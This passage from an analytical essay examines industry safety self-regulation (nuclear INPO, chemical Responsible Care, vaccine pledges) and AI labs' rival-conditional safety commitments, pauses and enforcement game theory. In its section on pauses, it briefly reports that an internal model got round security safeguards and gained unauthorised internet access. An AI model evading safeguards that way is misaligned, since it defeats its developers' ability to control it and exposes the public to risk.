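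The penalties can be much more severe. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, and its concerns led the NRC to order the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. These penalties fell on the company that had broken the rules, whereas in the repeated game a company can punish a careless rival only by becoming careless too.

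Safety at American plants improved greatly over the following decades, and *Changing Business as Usual* reports that automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer. It is harder to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants and a plant that rarely shuts down also makes more money. Jeff Place of INPO gave the utilities' own teams most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO inspected some plants too leniently and that it depends on money from the companies it judges. Outsiders can't easily check whether the inspections were too lenient, because INPO's grades are secret.

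The case is also limited evidence about races. Most of these companies sold electricity in separate areas, so one that neglected maintenance could save money but wouldn't usually take customers from a careful company. INPO notes that some utilities now compete and still share safety information, which is encouraging, but the practice was already decades old when they began competing.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

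Chemical companies had a similar reason to cooperate. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

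In 1989 the main American chemical trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. The pollution code required them to keep reducing waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

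Each company also assessed its own progress and reported it to the association, with no outside check. The association could expel members, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it often limits the penalties competitors can agree to impose on each other.

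Economists expect two problems with such a programme. Companies with poor records may join to hide among better ones, and members may adopt the rules on paper without following them. Others reply that persuasion can be enough, because members meet often, learn from each other and can embarrass a laggard in front of its peers. *Changing Business as Usual* takes this view and attributes the programme's success mainly to executives who pressured their counterparts at industry meetings.

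King and Lenox found that the programme's members reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the chemical industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). This implies that companies outside the programme were cutting pollution faster. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

This does not prove that the programme made members worse, since the companies that joined may already have been different. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, try to correct for that using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list that study and King and Lenox's among those that find such programmes counterproductive, but they also cite research that finds reductions in pollution. The association began to require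 certification by outside auditors in 2005, so the earlier studies cover the programme when it was weakest.

Another weakness was that many chemical firms did not belong to the association. It had about 180 members when King and Lenox wrote. Those members produced most of the industry's output, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data cover 1,759 firms. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of several trade associations, notes that firms can enjoy many of the benefits of an association's work without joining it. A better reputation for the chemical industry would be one such benefit.

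Responsible Care changed very little for a company deciding whether to spend money on cleaner production. The program didn't show whether competitors were spending the money too, and a company that did nothing could keep its membership. The payoff for being the only one to cut corners was still close to 9.

### Nine vaccine makers

On 8 September 2020 the heads of nine companies developing Covid-19 vaccines, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, publicly pledged to apply for approval or emergency use only after a large final-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. Russia had approved a vaccine without such a trial the month before, and many Americans feared that their own government would do the same before the November election.

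The pledge was easy to check because a company can't secretly apply to sell a vaccine to the public, so rivals would have learned of a breach almost at once. Several of the companies also published detailed trial plans later that month. The pledge covered only the last step, applying for permission to sell, and the companies kept competing fiercely to reach it, for example by manufacturing doses before they had trial results.

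Vaccine makers in Russia and China did not join the pledge, and China had already begun giving vaccines to some people before final-stage trials were complete. This probably put little pressure on the nine companies that signed, because those vaccines were not competing for approval in the United States. The pledge set no penalty, but a company that broke it would have had trouble persuading people to take its vaccine.

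None of the nine companies that signed the pledge applied for approval in the United States before its large trial had produced results, but the pledge was probably not the reason. American regulators had to approve any vaccine, and in October they asked for at least two months of follow-up on at least half the participants. If each company already expected regulators to turn down an early application, it learned nothing new about its rivals from the pledge. The pledge was probably meant mainly for the public, whose trust all nine needed.

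| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | Vaccine pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What competitors learned about each other | Every site's grade, once a year | Little, since companies assessed themselves | Whether a company had applied for approval |
| Who stayed outside | No company with a US reactor licence | Most chemical firms, though not the largest producers | Russian and Chinese makers |
| Cost of a breach | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible shutdown | Pressure at meetings | Public distrust and probable rejection |
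| Result | Safer plants, with several possible causes | Members improved more slowly than the industry as a whole | No early US applications, which regulators would probably have rejected anyway |

### Could oil companies copy the nuclear industry?

The oil spill commission asked whether an equivalent of INPO would work for offshore drilling. Oil companies, like nuclear ones, had learned that an accident at one company could hurt all the others, because the industry's reputation depended on its worst performers. Responsible Care shows that a shared reputation isn't enough to make self-regulation work. It gives an industry a reason to want rules, but it also means that a company gets little credit for behaving well and may go unnoticed when it behaves badly.

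The number of companies was one obstacle. In 2011 the United States had 26 companies running reactors at 66 fixed sites, while the companies in offshore drilling ranged from global oil companies to small independent ones, and their contractors were involved too. In the repeated game, cooperation is harder to sustain with more companies if a shortcut by any one of them ends it. Suppose a developer has five rivals who decide independently. If everyone notices a breach within one period, the developer should not cut corners as long as each rival is no more than 42% likely to do so from the start. If they need ten periods, the limit is about 8%.

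A small industry may not be cohesive, however. The commission notes that before Three Mile Island each nuclear company had reportedly behaved like an "island unto itself". The accident and INPO itself may have created some of the unity that seems to have made INPO possible.

Secrecy was the second obstacle. Nuclear plants used a small number of well-known designs, so a visiting engineer from another company would see few commercial secrets. Drilling companies used new technology in changing locations, and their chief regulator warned that they might be reluctant to let competitors inspect it. The drilling companies also wanted assurance that cooperating on safety wouldn't expose them to antitrust claims.

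The commission thought a credible penalty would be easier to arrange. The federal government manages offshore oil on the public's behalf, so it could refuse to lease drilling sites to any company that did not join a safety institute. The commission insisted that such an institute should add to government inspection and never replace it, and cited coal ash as a warning. Electric utilities, the industry that made INPO work, opposed regulation of the toxic ash from their coal plants and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the federal regulator held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

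There are only a few leading AI companies, as there were only a few nuclear companies. But secrecy makes their pledges to each other hard to check, as it did in the oil industry, because much of the information an inspector would need is also what rivals would most like to copy.

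## AI companies' safety commitments that depend on rivals

Unlike the nine vaccine makers, who all made the same promise on the same day, AI companies have mostly made their safety commitments separately, each in its own policy. Several of these policies include a clause about what the company may do if a rival is less careful. Anthropic has widened this exception in its Responsible Scaling Policy. When it first published the policy in September 2023, it allowed itself to depart from its commitments only in an emergency. Since February 2026, it has reserved its strongest promises for cases in which it is well ahead of its competitors or can see that they are being careful too.

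### How an exception became the rule

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons. If it couldn't get the safeguards ready in time, it would pause development and release. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, say the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a "clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it.

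The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. That developer no longer had to be a bad actor, so an ordinary competitor could trigger the exception. Anthropic added that it would then try seriously to persuade the US government to act. These terms were in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as binding. Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them.

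Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic now separates the precautions it will take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. The first group includes its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. The second includes security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises that the company will promote these recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

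### Three situations and a missing one

An appendix to the policy covers three situations involving competitors. The table is based on version 3.4, from July 2026, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that helps double the pace of AI progress.

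| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is well ahead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
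| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard reduces risk significantly more, and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The list omits the most worrying situation, in which a competitor is close behind and its precautions are weak or unknown to outsiders. There, Anthropic promises nothing beyond what it would do anyway. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. But every company has that freedom, so a rival learns little from the statement.

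The promise for the first situation may also be short-lived, because delay uses up the lead it depends on. Amodei writes that American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart (passage reposted on the forum LessWrong in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic needs longer than that to assemble a strong argument for safety, it can stop waiting before it has one.

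### What the new default does to an assurance game

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not have similar ones. They say it now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same, or if it has a clear lead.

Both rules make sense in an assurance game, and a developer that could see exactly what its rival was doing would act the same way under either. The rules lead to different results when two developers have no evidence about each other. With the payoffs of the running example, each gets 8 if both are careful unless they see a shortcut, but only 3 if both wait to see care before being careful. Their payoffs fall even though they want the same things in both cases and neither has done anything to alarm the other.

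The gap widens with more rivals. Suppose each rival is 90% likely to be careful, and a developer has a 50% chance of getting strong evidence about any one of them, whether or not that rival is careful.

| Number of rivals | Chance that all are careful | Developer is careful unless it has evidence of a shortcut | Developer is careful only if it has evidence that all are careful |
|---|---|---|---|
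| 1 | 90% | 95% | 45% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 20% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 2% |

Both rules would give the figures in the second column if the evidence were perfect. When it is patchy, a developer that waits for proof that all five rivals are doing their safety work will almost never get it, even if they all are. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its three situations applies.

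The older rule isn't always better. In the running example, a developer with five rivals should be careful only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that all of them will be, so 59% is just too low. A developer that switches to the newer rule is therefore judging that at least one rival will probably cut corners. Anthropic wrote that it was preparing for a world in which others press ahead without strong safeguards, which "has not yet arisen" but which it considered likely enough to plan for. It changed its policy because of how it expected rivals to act, which is the first step of a self-fulfilling race. Williams and Freund worry about the next step, in which other companies use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

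They also give a reason to think the change matters less than it seems. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because of the footnote. If rivals doubted it too, the old promise can't have reassured them much.

A conditional promise can also deter a rival that an unconditional one would tempt to cut corners. Suppose a rival would get 9 by being the only one to cut corners. If Anthropic promised to be careful no matter what, the rival would cut corners and get 9, leaving Anthropic with 0. If Anthropic instead promised to match the care it can see, and the rival believed this, the rival could get 8 by visibly committing itself to care but only 3 by cutting corners.

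But the rival has to believe that the promise will last. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a change, the board approves it, and the company need not publish the new text until the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Most of the later changes were small, but a rival that had slowed down because of the appendix might get no notice before Anthropic rewrote it.

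### Anthropic's reasons and GovAI's response

The argument for making safety commitments depend on rivals is that if one company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and so to benefit the public. On this view, careful development that nobody copies does little good for the world or the company.

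This could be true, but any company that thinks itself more responsible than its competitors can use the same argument. If several do, each has a public-spirited reason to keep up with the rest. The argument also assumes that the others would not slow down in response. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts that they would, and Gan's predicts that they would only partly.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it gave other reasons that have less to do with competitors. The danger thresholds were hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were so slow that more powerful models were available before the results came in. With such unclear evidence, Anthropic had a weak case for asking governments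 and other companies to act, when political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Some of the later safeguards were also more than any company could put in place alone. The research institute RAND had described its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund also mention that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

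Biggs' question helps sort these reasons. Even if Anthropic had known that every competitor would be careful, it could not have measured the thresholds precisely or met RAND's highest standard. But it might have kept its promise to pause, since it would not have lost its position if everyone had paused. Expectations about rivals can therefore explain part of the rewrite, probably the part that mattered most to outsiders.

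Anthropic also reports some success in setting an example. Within months of its first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now done so. Some companies also added filters against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic found that it could afford these filters and the accompanying security measures, and it has promised to keep them regardless of what others do. A company can sustain safeguards that it can afford alone without expecting rivals to adopt them. Anthropic has turned the expensive safeguards, which do depend on that expectation, into recommendations.

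Williams and Freund mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking its promise to pause would have caused a scandal, and keeping it would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously. The new policy replaces that promise with a requirement for regular Risk Reports on Anthropic's models. If Anthropic reports that the risk is too high and justifies going ahead anyway, they think the reaction will not be the same. Anthropic also sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports, with independent review only in narrow circumstances.

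They still prefer the new policy to the alternatives. Anthropic could have honoured its promise and fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise and later used the exception, but that would have tempted it to argue that its own model added little to the danger. Williams and Freund think dropping the promise openly and explaining why was the most honest of the three options, and they note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

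They also welcome the Risk Reports' coverage of models Anthropic uses internally as well as those it sells. This is useful in a race because rivals know least about what a company does before release. But the reports describe only Anthropic, so they may help competitors trust it without giving Anthropic any reason to trust its competitors.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 resembles Anthropic's older arrangement. OpenAI promised particular safeguards for dangerous capabilities but reserved the right to adjust them if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than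 the other developer.

The last condition limits how far two companies can weaken each other's safeguards, since a company that keeps to it can relax its own in response to a careless rival but must remain more protective than that rival. If the least protective company in the field does almost nothing, though, being slightly more protective is a low standard. The condition about public acknowledgement may be more valuable, because rivals who trust OpenAI to keep it can take its silence as a sign that it hasn't relaxed anything.

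In the February 2025 revision of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind took a position close to Anthropic's current one, a year before Anthropic adopted it. It recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, because they would do little for society unless all the relevant developers adopted them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others followed similar rules, and it attached no conditions like OpenAI's.

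One careless developer could therefore give all three companies a reason to do less, so the weakest company matters more than the average one.

### Pacing the frontier

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he proposed a way to supply the evidence that such promises need. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

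Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step doesn't slow anyone down, but without it a company can't know whether the others have slowed down. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By the end of November, METR, SecureBio and Accenture had people working inside Anthropic, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

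Amodei also explained why he had opposed a slowdown in 2023. Models then could not deceive or act on their own to any important degree, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He argued that they would now learn a great deal from an extra year or two. If he is right, companies benefit more from all being careful than they did in 2023, so a company can reasonably be careful with less confidence that its rivals will be too.

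His rivals agreed on the evening the essay appeared, but their agreement is weak evidence about what they would do, since even a reckless company would like its competitors to slow down.

On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties for breaking those promises. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits it with advocating steps similar to the industry-wide evaluators he proposes. The audits make it stronger than Responsible Care was in its early years, when chemical companies assessed themselves, but it lacks the insurer and the regulator that backed INPO, the nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body. Gan expects that the accord won't slow the race. An audit that stays private also won't trigger Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors,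 because Anthropic itself would need strong evidence about them.

OpenAI's leaders returned to the subject on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his second essay. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Reece thinks Amodei worries mostly about how fast AI improves, while Altman and Brockman worry mostly about how far it gets ahead of people. Companies that all want a limit can still fail to coordinate if they want different limits.

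Reece also thinks OpenAI wants Anthropic to publish each model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, as OpenAI does. Rivals would then learn about capability rather than conduct. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, such openness can make a close race more dangerous. However, it would also help companies check an agreed limit on speed.

Amodei puts much of his hope in what he calls a race to the top, in which a careful company makes its rivals more careful. For example, when people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

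Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may mention a practice they don't much care about, giving other companies a false idea of its importance. If those companies adopt the practice anyway, a false belief will have improved their behaviour, the reverse of Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy.

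Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have influence, and by doing so it encourages others to hurry towards superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the strategy works best for the leading company but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record justifies it on balance, though nobody has measured whether the company does more to spread precautions or to speed up development.

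### Can a company stop alone?

In autumn 2026, two companies paused or postponed training without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that an internal model had got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic then postponed pretraining, the first long stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January.

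Some companies can stop alone. People who deny this usually mean only that a company can't hold back for long, or for the sake of dangers that fall mostly on others, without losing its competitive position.

OpenAI's pause hardly tests the weaker claim. It lasted 11 days, about an eighth of a three-month lead. It also followed a failure in OpenAI's own systems, and a model that escapes its developer's control threatens the developer whatever competitors do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the hazard is high enough, slowing down at the safety threshold is the better choice even if the rival keeps racing. OpenAI may have concluded that the hazard was that high until it had repaired its defences. The pause is good evidence that fear of rivals doesn't override every other concern, but it can't show what OpenAI would do about a danger that took a year to fix.

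Anthropic's delay looks like a better test. Amodei wrote that it was proactive and that no incident had prompted it. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because it was almost half of a three-month lead.

The delay may have been much less of a setback than it sounds, however, because Anthropic continued its other research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other new measure, which could matter more, is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

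| Waiting period, if it applied throughout AI's takeoff | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland assumes that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Even so, they suggest that the length of a pause is a poor guide to what a company has given up. If the six-week delay set Anthropic back by only a few days, it is weak evidence that the company is willing to fall behind, but competitors also have little excuse for not doing the same.

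Anthropic has made other sacrifices that are harder to dismiss. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The company had also held back the general release of some models until it could improve its filters against misuse, and restricted its employees' use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring.

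The company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. If investors regularly rewarded caution, the payoff to a company that was careful alone would be well above the 0 of the running example. But this was one morning's trading in a company that had gone public that month. Rumours had also spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so some buyers may have taken the delay as a sign that its next model would be powerful.

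Lifland goes much further and argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The United States would learn about China's intentions from its response to the pause, and would risk only as much of its lead as the pause used up. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says the world must not let authoritarian states build AI first, though he also thinks careful choices could make the risks very small.

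### Reasons and excuses

When a company mentions its rivals, it may be giving the cause of its decision or justifying one it would have made anyway. A developer that would gain 9 from a lone shortcut will cut corners whatever its rivals do, but it will prefer to blame them because this makes it look like a developer that would gain only 6. Lotz notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, but a company can truthfully say this whether or not the disadvantage determines what it does.

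One way to test whether fear of rivals explains a missing commitment is to look at precautions that would barely slow a company down. Fear of rivals can explain why Anthropic won't promise to stop for a year. It doesn't explain well why Anthropic has no rule requiring its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability, which Williams and Freund suggest as a fairly undemanding commitment. Version 3.0 required the board to approve a Risk Report when the case for going ahead rested partly on how little the model would add to existing risk. Williams and Freund also suggest a minimum level of staffing or investment for safety goals. Fear of rivals could partly explain the lack of such a minimum, since people who work on safety are not available to build the next model.

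Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even though, by its own account, the situation it feared had not arisen. If rivalry was the reason, Anthropic was responding to a forecast of what competitors would do rather than to something they had already done. Outsiders can't check such a forecast the way they could check a claim that a named competitor had released a dangerous model without safeguards, which OpenAI's framework would require OpenAI to confirm.

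A company may also show restraint for reasons it doesn't state. In the weeks before Anthropic's delay, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Democrats had won the House of Representatives after promising to regulate AI. Any of these events, or a sincere worry about the next model, might have made a delay attractive even if no other company had been careful first.

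Amodei made one promise in his second essay that does not depend on what rivals do. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This is consistent with the company's argument for staying in the race, because a developer that thought safe AI was impossible could no longer claim that its own version would be safer than a rival's. The decision is harder for a company that thinks it could make its next model safe with another year of work but sees a competitor three months behind. Anthropic's policy leaves the decision whether to delay in that case to the company's judgement at the time.

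## When regulation changes what rivals expect

A law can take the decision about whether to cut corners away from a developer. It can also bind a competitor three months behind, which may matter more in a self-fulfilling race, because a developer that expects its rivals to obey the law has less reason to cut corners itself.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a regulator fines developers for cutting corners. Let *f* be the expected fine, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In the running example, a shortcut then pays 6 − *f* against a careful rival and 3 − *f* against a careless one, and the belief threshold becomes

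(2 + *f*) / 5

Each one-point increase in the expected fine, *f*, raises the threshold by 20 percentage points. Once *f* is above 0.5, being careful is the risk-dominant choice, so a developer that knows nothing about its rival should be careful. Once *f* is above 3, being careful has the higher payoff even against a rival that is certain to cut corners, so the developer's beliefs about its rival no longer affect its best choice.

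If a lone shortcut pays 9, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is (*f* − 1)/2. A fine below 1 doesn't change the developers' choices, because a shortcut still pays more than 8 against a careful rival. A fine between 1 and 3 creates an assurance game, in which both developers can rationally take care. But if each still expects the other to cut corners, both will do so and pay the fine.

| Expected fine (*f*) | Threshold if a lone shortcut pays 6 | Threshold if a lone shortcut pays 9 |
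|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | None: shortcuts always pay more |
| 0.5 | 50% | None: shortcuts always pay more |
| 1.5 | 70% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| Above 3 | None: care always pays more | None: care always pays more |

A government could easily misread the middle of the last column. If it introduced a fine of 1.5 and saw no improvement, it might conclude that nothing would make the companies careful, even though both would be careful if each thought the other was at least 75% likely to be careful.

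Much smaller fines can work when developers differ in their private taste for shortcuts. In the earlier example of contagion, those tastes ran from −2 to 2.2, and the 5% of developers who always cut corners eventually drew in everyone else. An expected fine of just over 0.2 makes even those 5% willing to be careful with a careful rival, which removes the doubt that started the contagion. An expected fine of just over 1 reverses the process. The most cautious developers then do their safety work even if they are sure their rival won't, which makes care a little safer for the next most cautious, and so on until everyone is careful and no one is fined.

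These are expected fines, and shortcuts are hard to detect. If the regulator catches one shortcut in four, the penalty must be 12 for the expected fine to be 3. That is more than the 8 a developer gets when everything goes well, so some companies might be unable to pay it.

Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly fine one careful developer in ten, a careful developer facing a penalty of 12 expects to lose 1.2. The penalty then deters only as well as a fine of 1.8 imposed without error, and the threshold is 76% instead of 100%.

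### An inspector who can fine only one company

Fines also deter less if many companies break the rule at once. Suppose the penalty is 4 and the inspector always spots a shortcut but has the staff to pursue only one case. If both developers cut corners, the inspector picks one at random, so each expects to pay 2.

| Own choice | Rival is careful | Rival takes shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 0 |
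| Shortcuts | 2 | 1 |

A penalty of 4 would end the race if the inspector could impose it on both developers. But the inspector can pursue only one case, so both cutting corners remains an equilibrium, because a developer that switched to care alone would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. Cutting corners is the better choice only if a developer thinks its rival is more than about 86% likely to do the same. That threshold is high, but developers in an industry where everyone already cuts corners may well be that pessimistic.

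Without hiring anyone, the inspector can stop both developers from cutting corners by announcing which one it will pursue first. That developer is now certain to be fined if it cuts corners. Even if its rival cuts corners, a shortcut brings it −1 and care brings it 0, so it is careful whatever the rival does. If the rival then cut corners, it would be the only offender, and the fine would leave it with 2 instead of 8. The rival is therefore careful too, and the inspector fines nobody.

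The advantage of publishing the inspection order grows with the number of developers. If six developers are all cutting corners and the inspector picks one at random, the penalty has to exceed 18 before any one of them would gain by being careful alone. With a published order, a penalty above 3 is enough, because each developer can work out that those ahead of it on the list will be careful. Below 3 the list doesn't help, since even the developer at the top would rather pay the penalty than be careful alone.

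The idea comes from the American crime researcher Mark Kleiman. His blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) describes two people, Al and Bob, who each pay $10 to obey a rule or $15 if punished for breaking it. The authorities can punish only one of them per round. Al chooses first and knows that if he breaks the rule, Bob will too, because an even chance of paying $15 costs less on average than a certain $10. Both therefore break it. If the authorities announce that they will punish Al whenever both break the rule, both obey it.

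Al and Bob are connected only by the shortage of punishment, since they aren't competing for anything. An overstretched regulator can therefore make companies' choices depend on each other even if their products are unrelated.

Kleiman had developed the argument at length in a report for the US Department of Justice, *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005). When offences are common, they overwhelm the authorities, so each offender faces less risk and offending stays common. The same town with the same police force can therefore settle at a high or a low crime rate. Kleiman recommends concentrating enforcement on one group or place, warning those people directly, and moving on once they comply, because it takes few resources to keep order after that. A temporary increase in enforcement can therefore have a lasting effect.

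His practical evidence is mixed. He cited a Hawaiian program in which judges warned people on probation that every failed drug test would immediately lead to a short jail stay. Early results were very good, but a later trial in four other states found no overall reduction in arrests. Companies with legal departments probably calculate more carefully than people on probation, so the theory should fit them better.

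A frontier AI regulator would have few companies to watch, but it could still have too few people who can judge a safety test. If so, it could tell companies in advance whose models it would examine first, or which kind of shortcut it would always act against.

### Why anyone believes the inspector

All of this assumes that the inspector will do what the law says, which the economist Kaushik Basu thinks economists have been too quick to assume. In his lecture *The Republic of Beliefs* (Basu, 2018), he considers a German driver who drove at 120 kilometres an hour in 1970 and slowed to 100 when the government imposed a limit in 1973. The car and the road had not changed, and a new law is only "ink on paper", so the driver must have slowed down because of a belief about what other people, including the police, would do.

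Basu starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 7 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 8 and the other player gets 1. A fine of 2 on cheating makes cooperation the best choice. Basu then adds the enforcer as a third player, who chooses between imposing the fine and looking away. The enforcer does better by standing ready to fine when both players cooperate (1 rather than 0), but by looking away when anyone cheats (2 rather than 1).

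The three-player game has two equilibria under the same legal text. If the players expect fines, they cooperate, and the enforcer has no reason to stop being strict. If they expect the enforcer to ignore cheating, they cheat, and the enforcer does ignore it. *Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) similarly describes laws as "cheap talk", which affects behaviour only through people's shared beliefs about how others will respond to it.

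A developer therefore has to judge the regulator as well as its rivals. If the law sets a penalty of 4 but developers see only a 10% chance that the regulator will impose it, the threshold rises from 40% to 48%, and cutting corners is still risk-dominant. Each developer also has to guess whether its rivals expect the regulator to enforce the law. A company that expects enforcement may still cut corners if it believes that its rivals do not expect it.

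Basu's argument can also help regulators. A rule with no penalty would do nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game it could bring about care if everyone expected everyone else to follow it, much as drivers keep to one side of the road. Drivers can see which side the others are on, but a developer can't see whether a competitor finished its tests, so a law that relies on expectations needs some way of keeping them accurate.

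### Medicines, airliners and diesel cars

Until 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937, the drug maker S. E. Massengill dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture without testing it for toxicity, killing more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it also required evidence that the drug worked.

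Requiring approval before sale protects careful companies in a way that a fine can't. A fine lowers the payoff for cutting corners, but if a reckless rival pays it and carries on, the careful company still loses its customers and gets 0. When regulators must approve a product first, a company that skips its trials has nothing to sell, so it can't take those customers. Drug companies still race under this rule to finish their trials.

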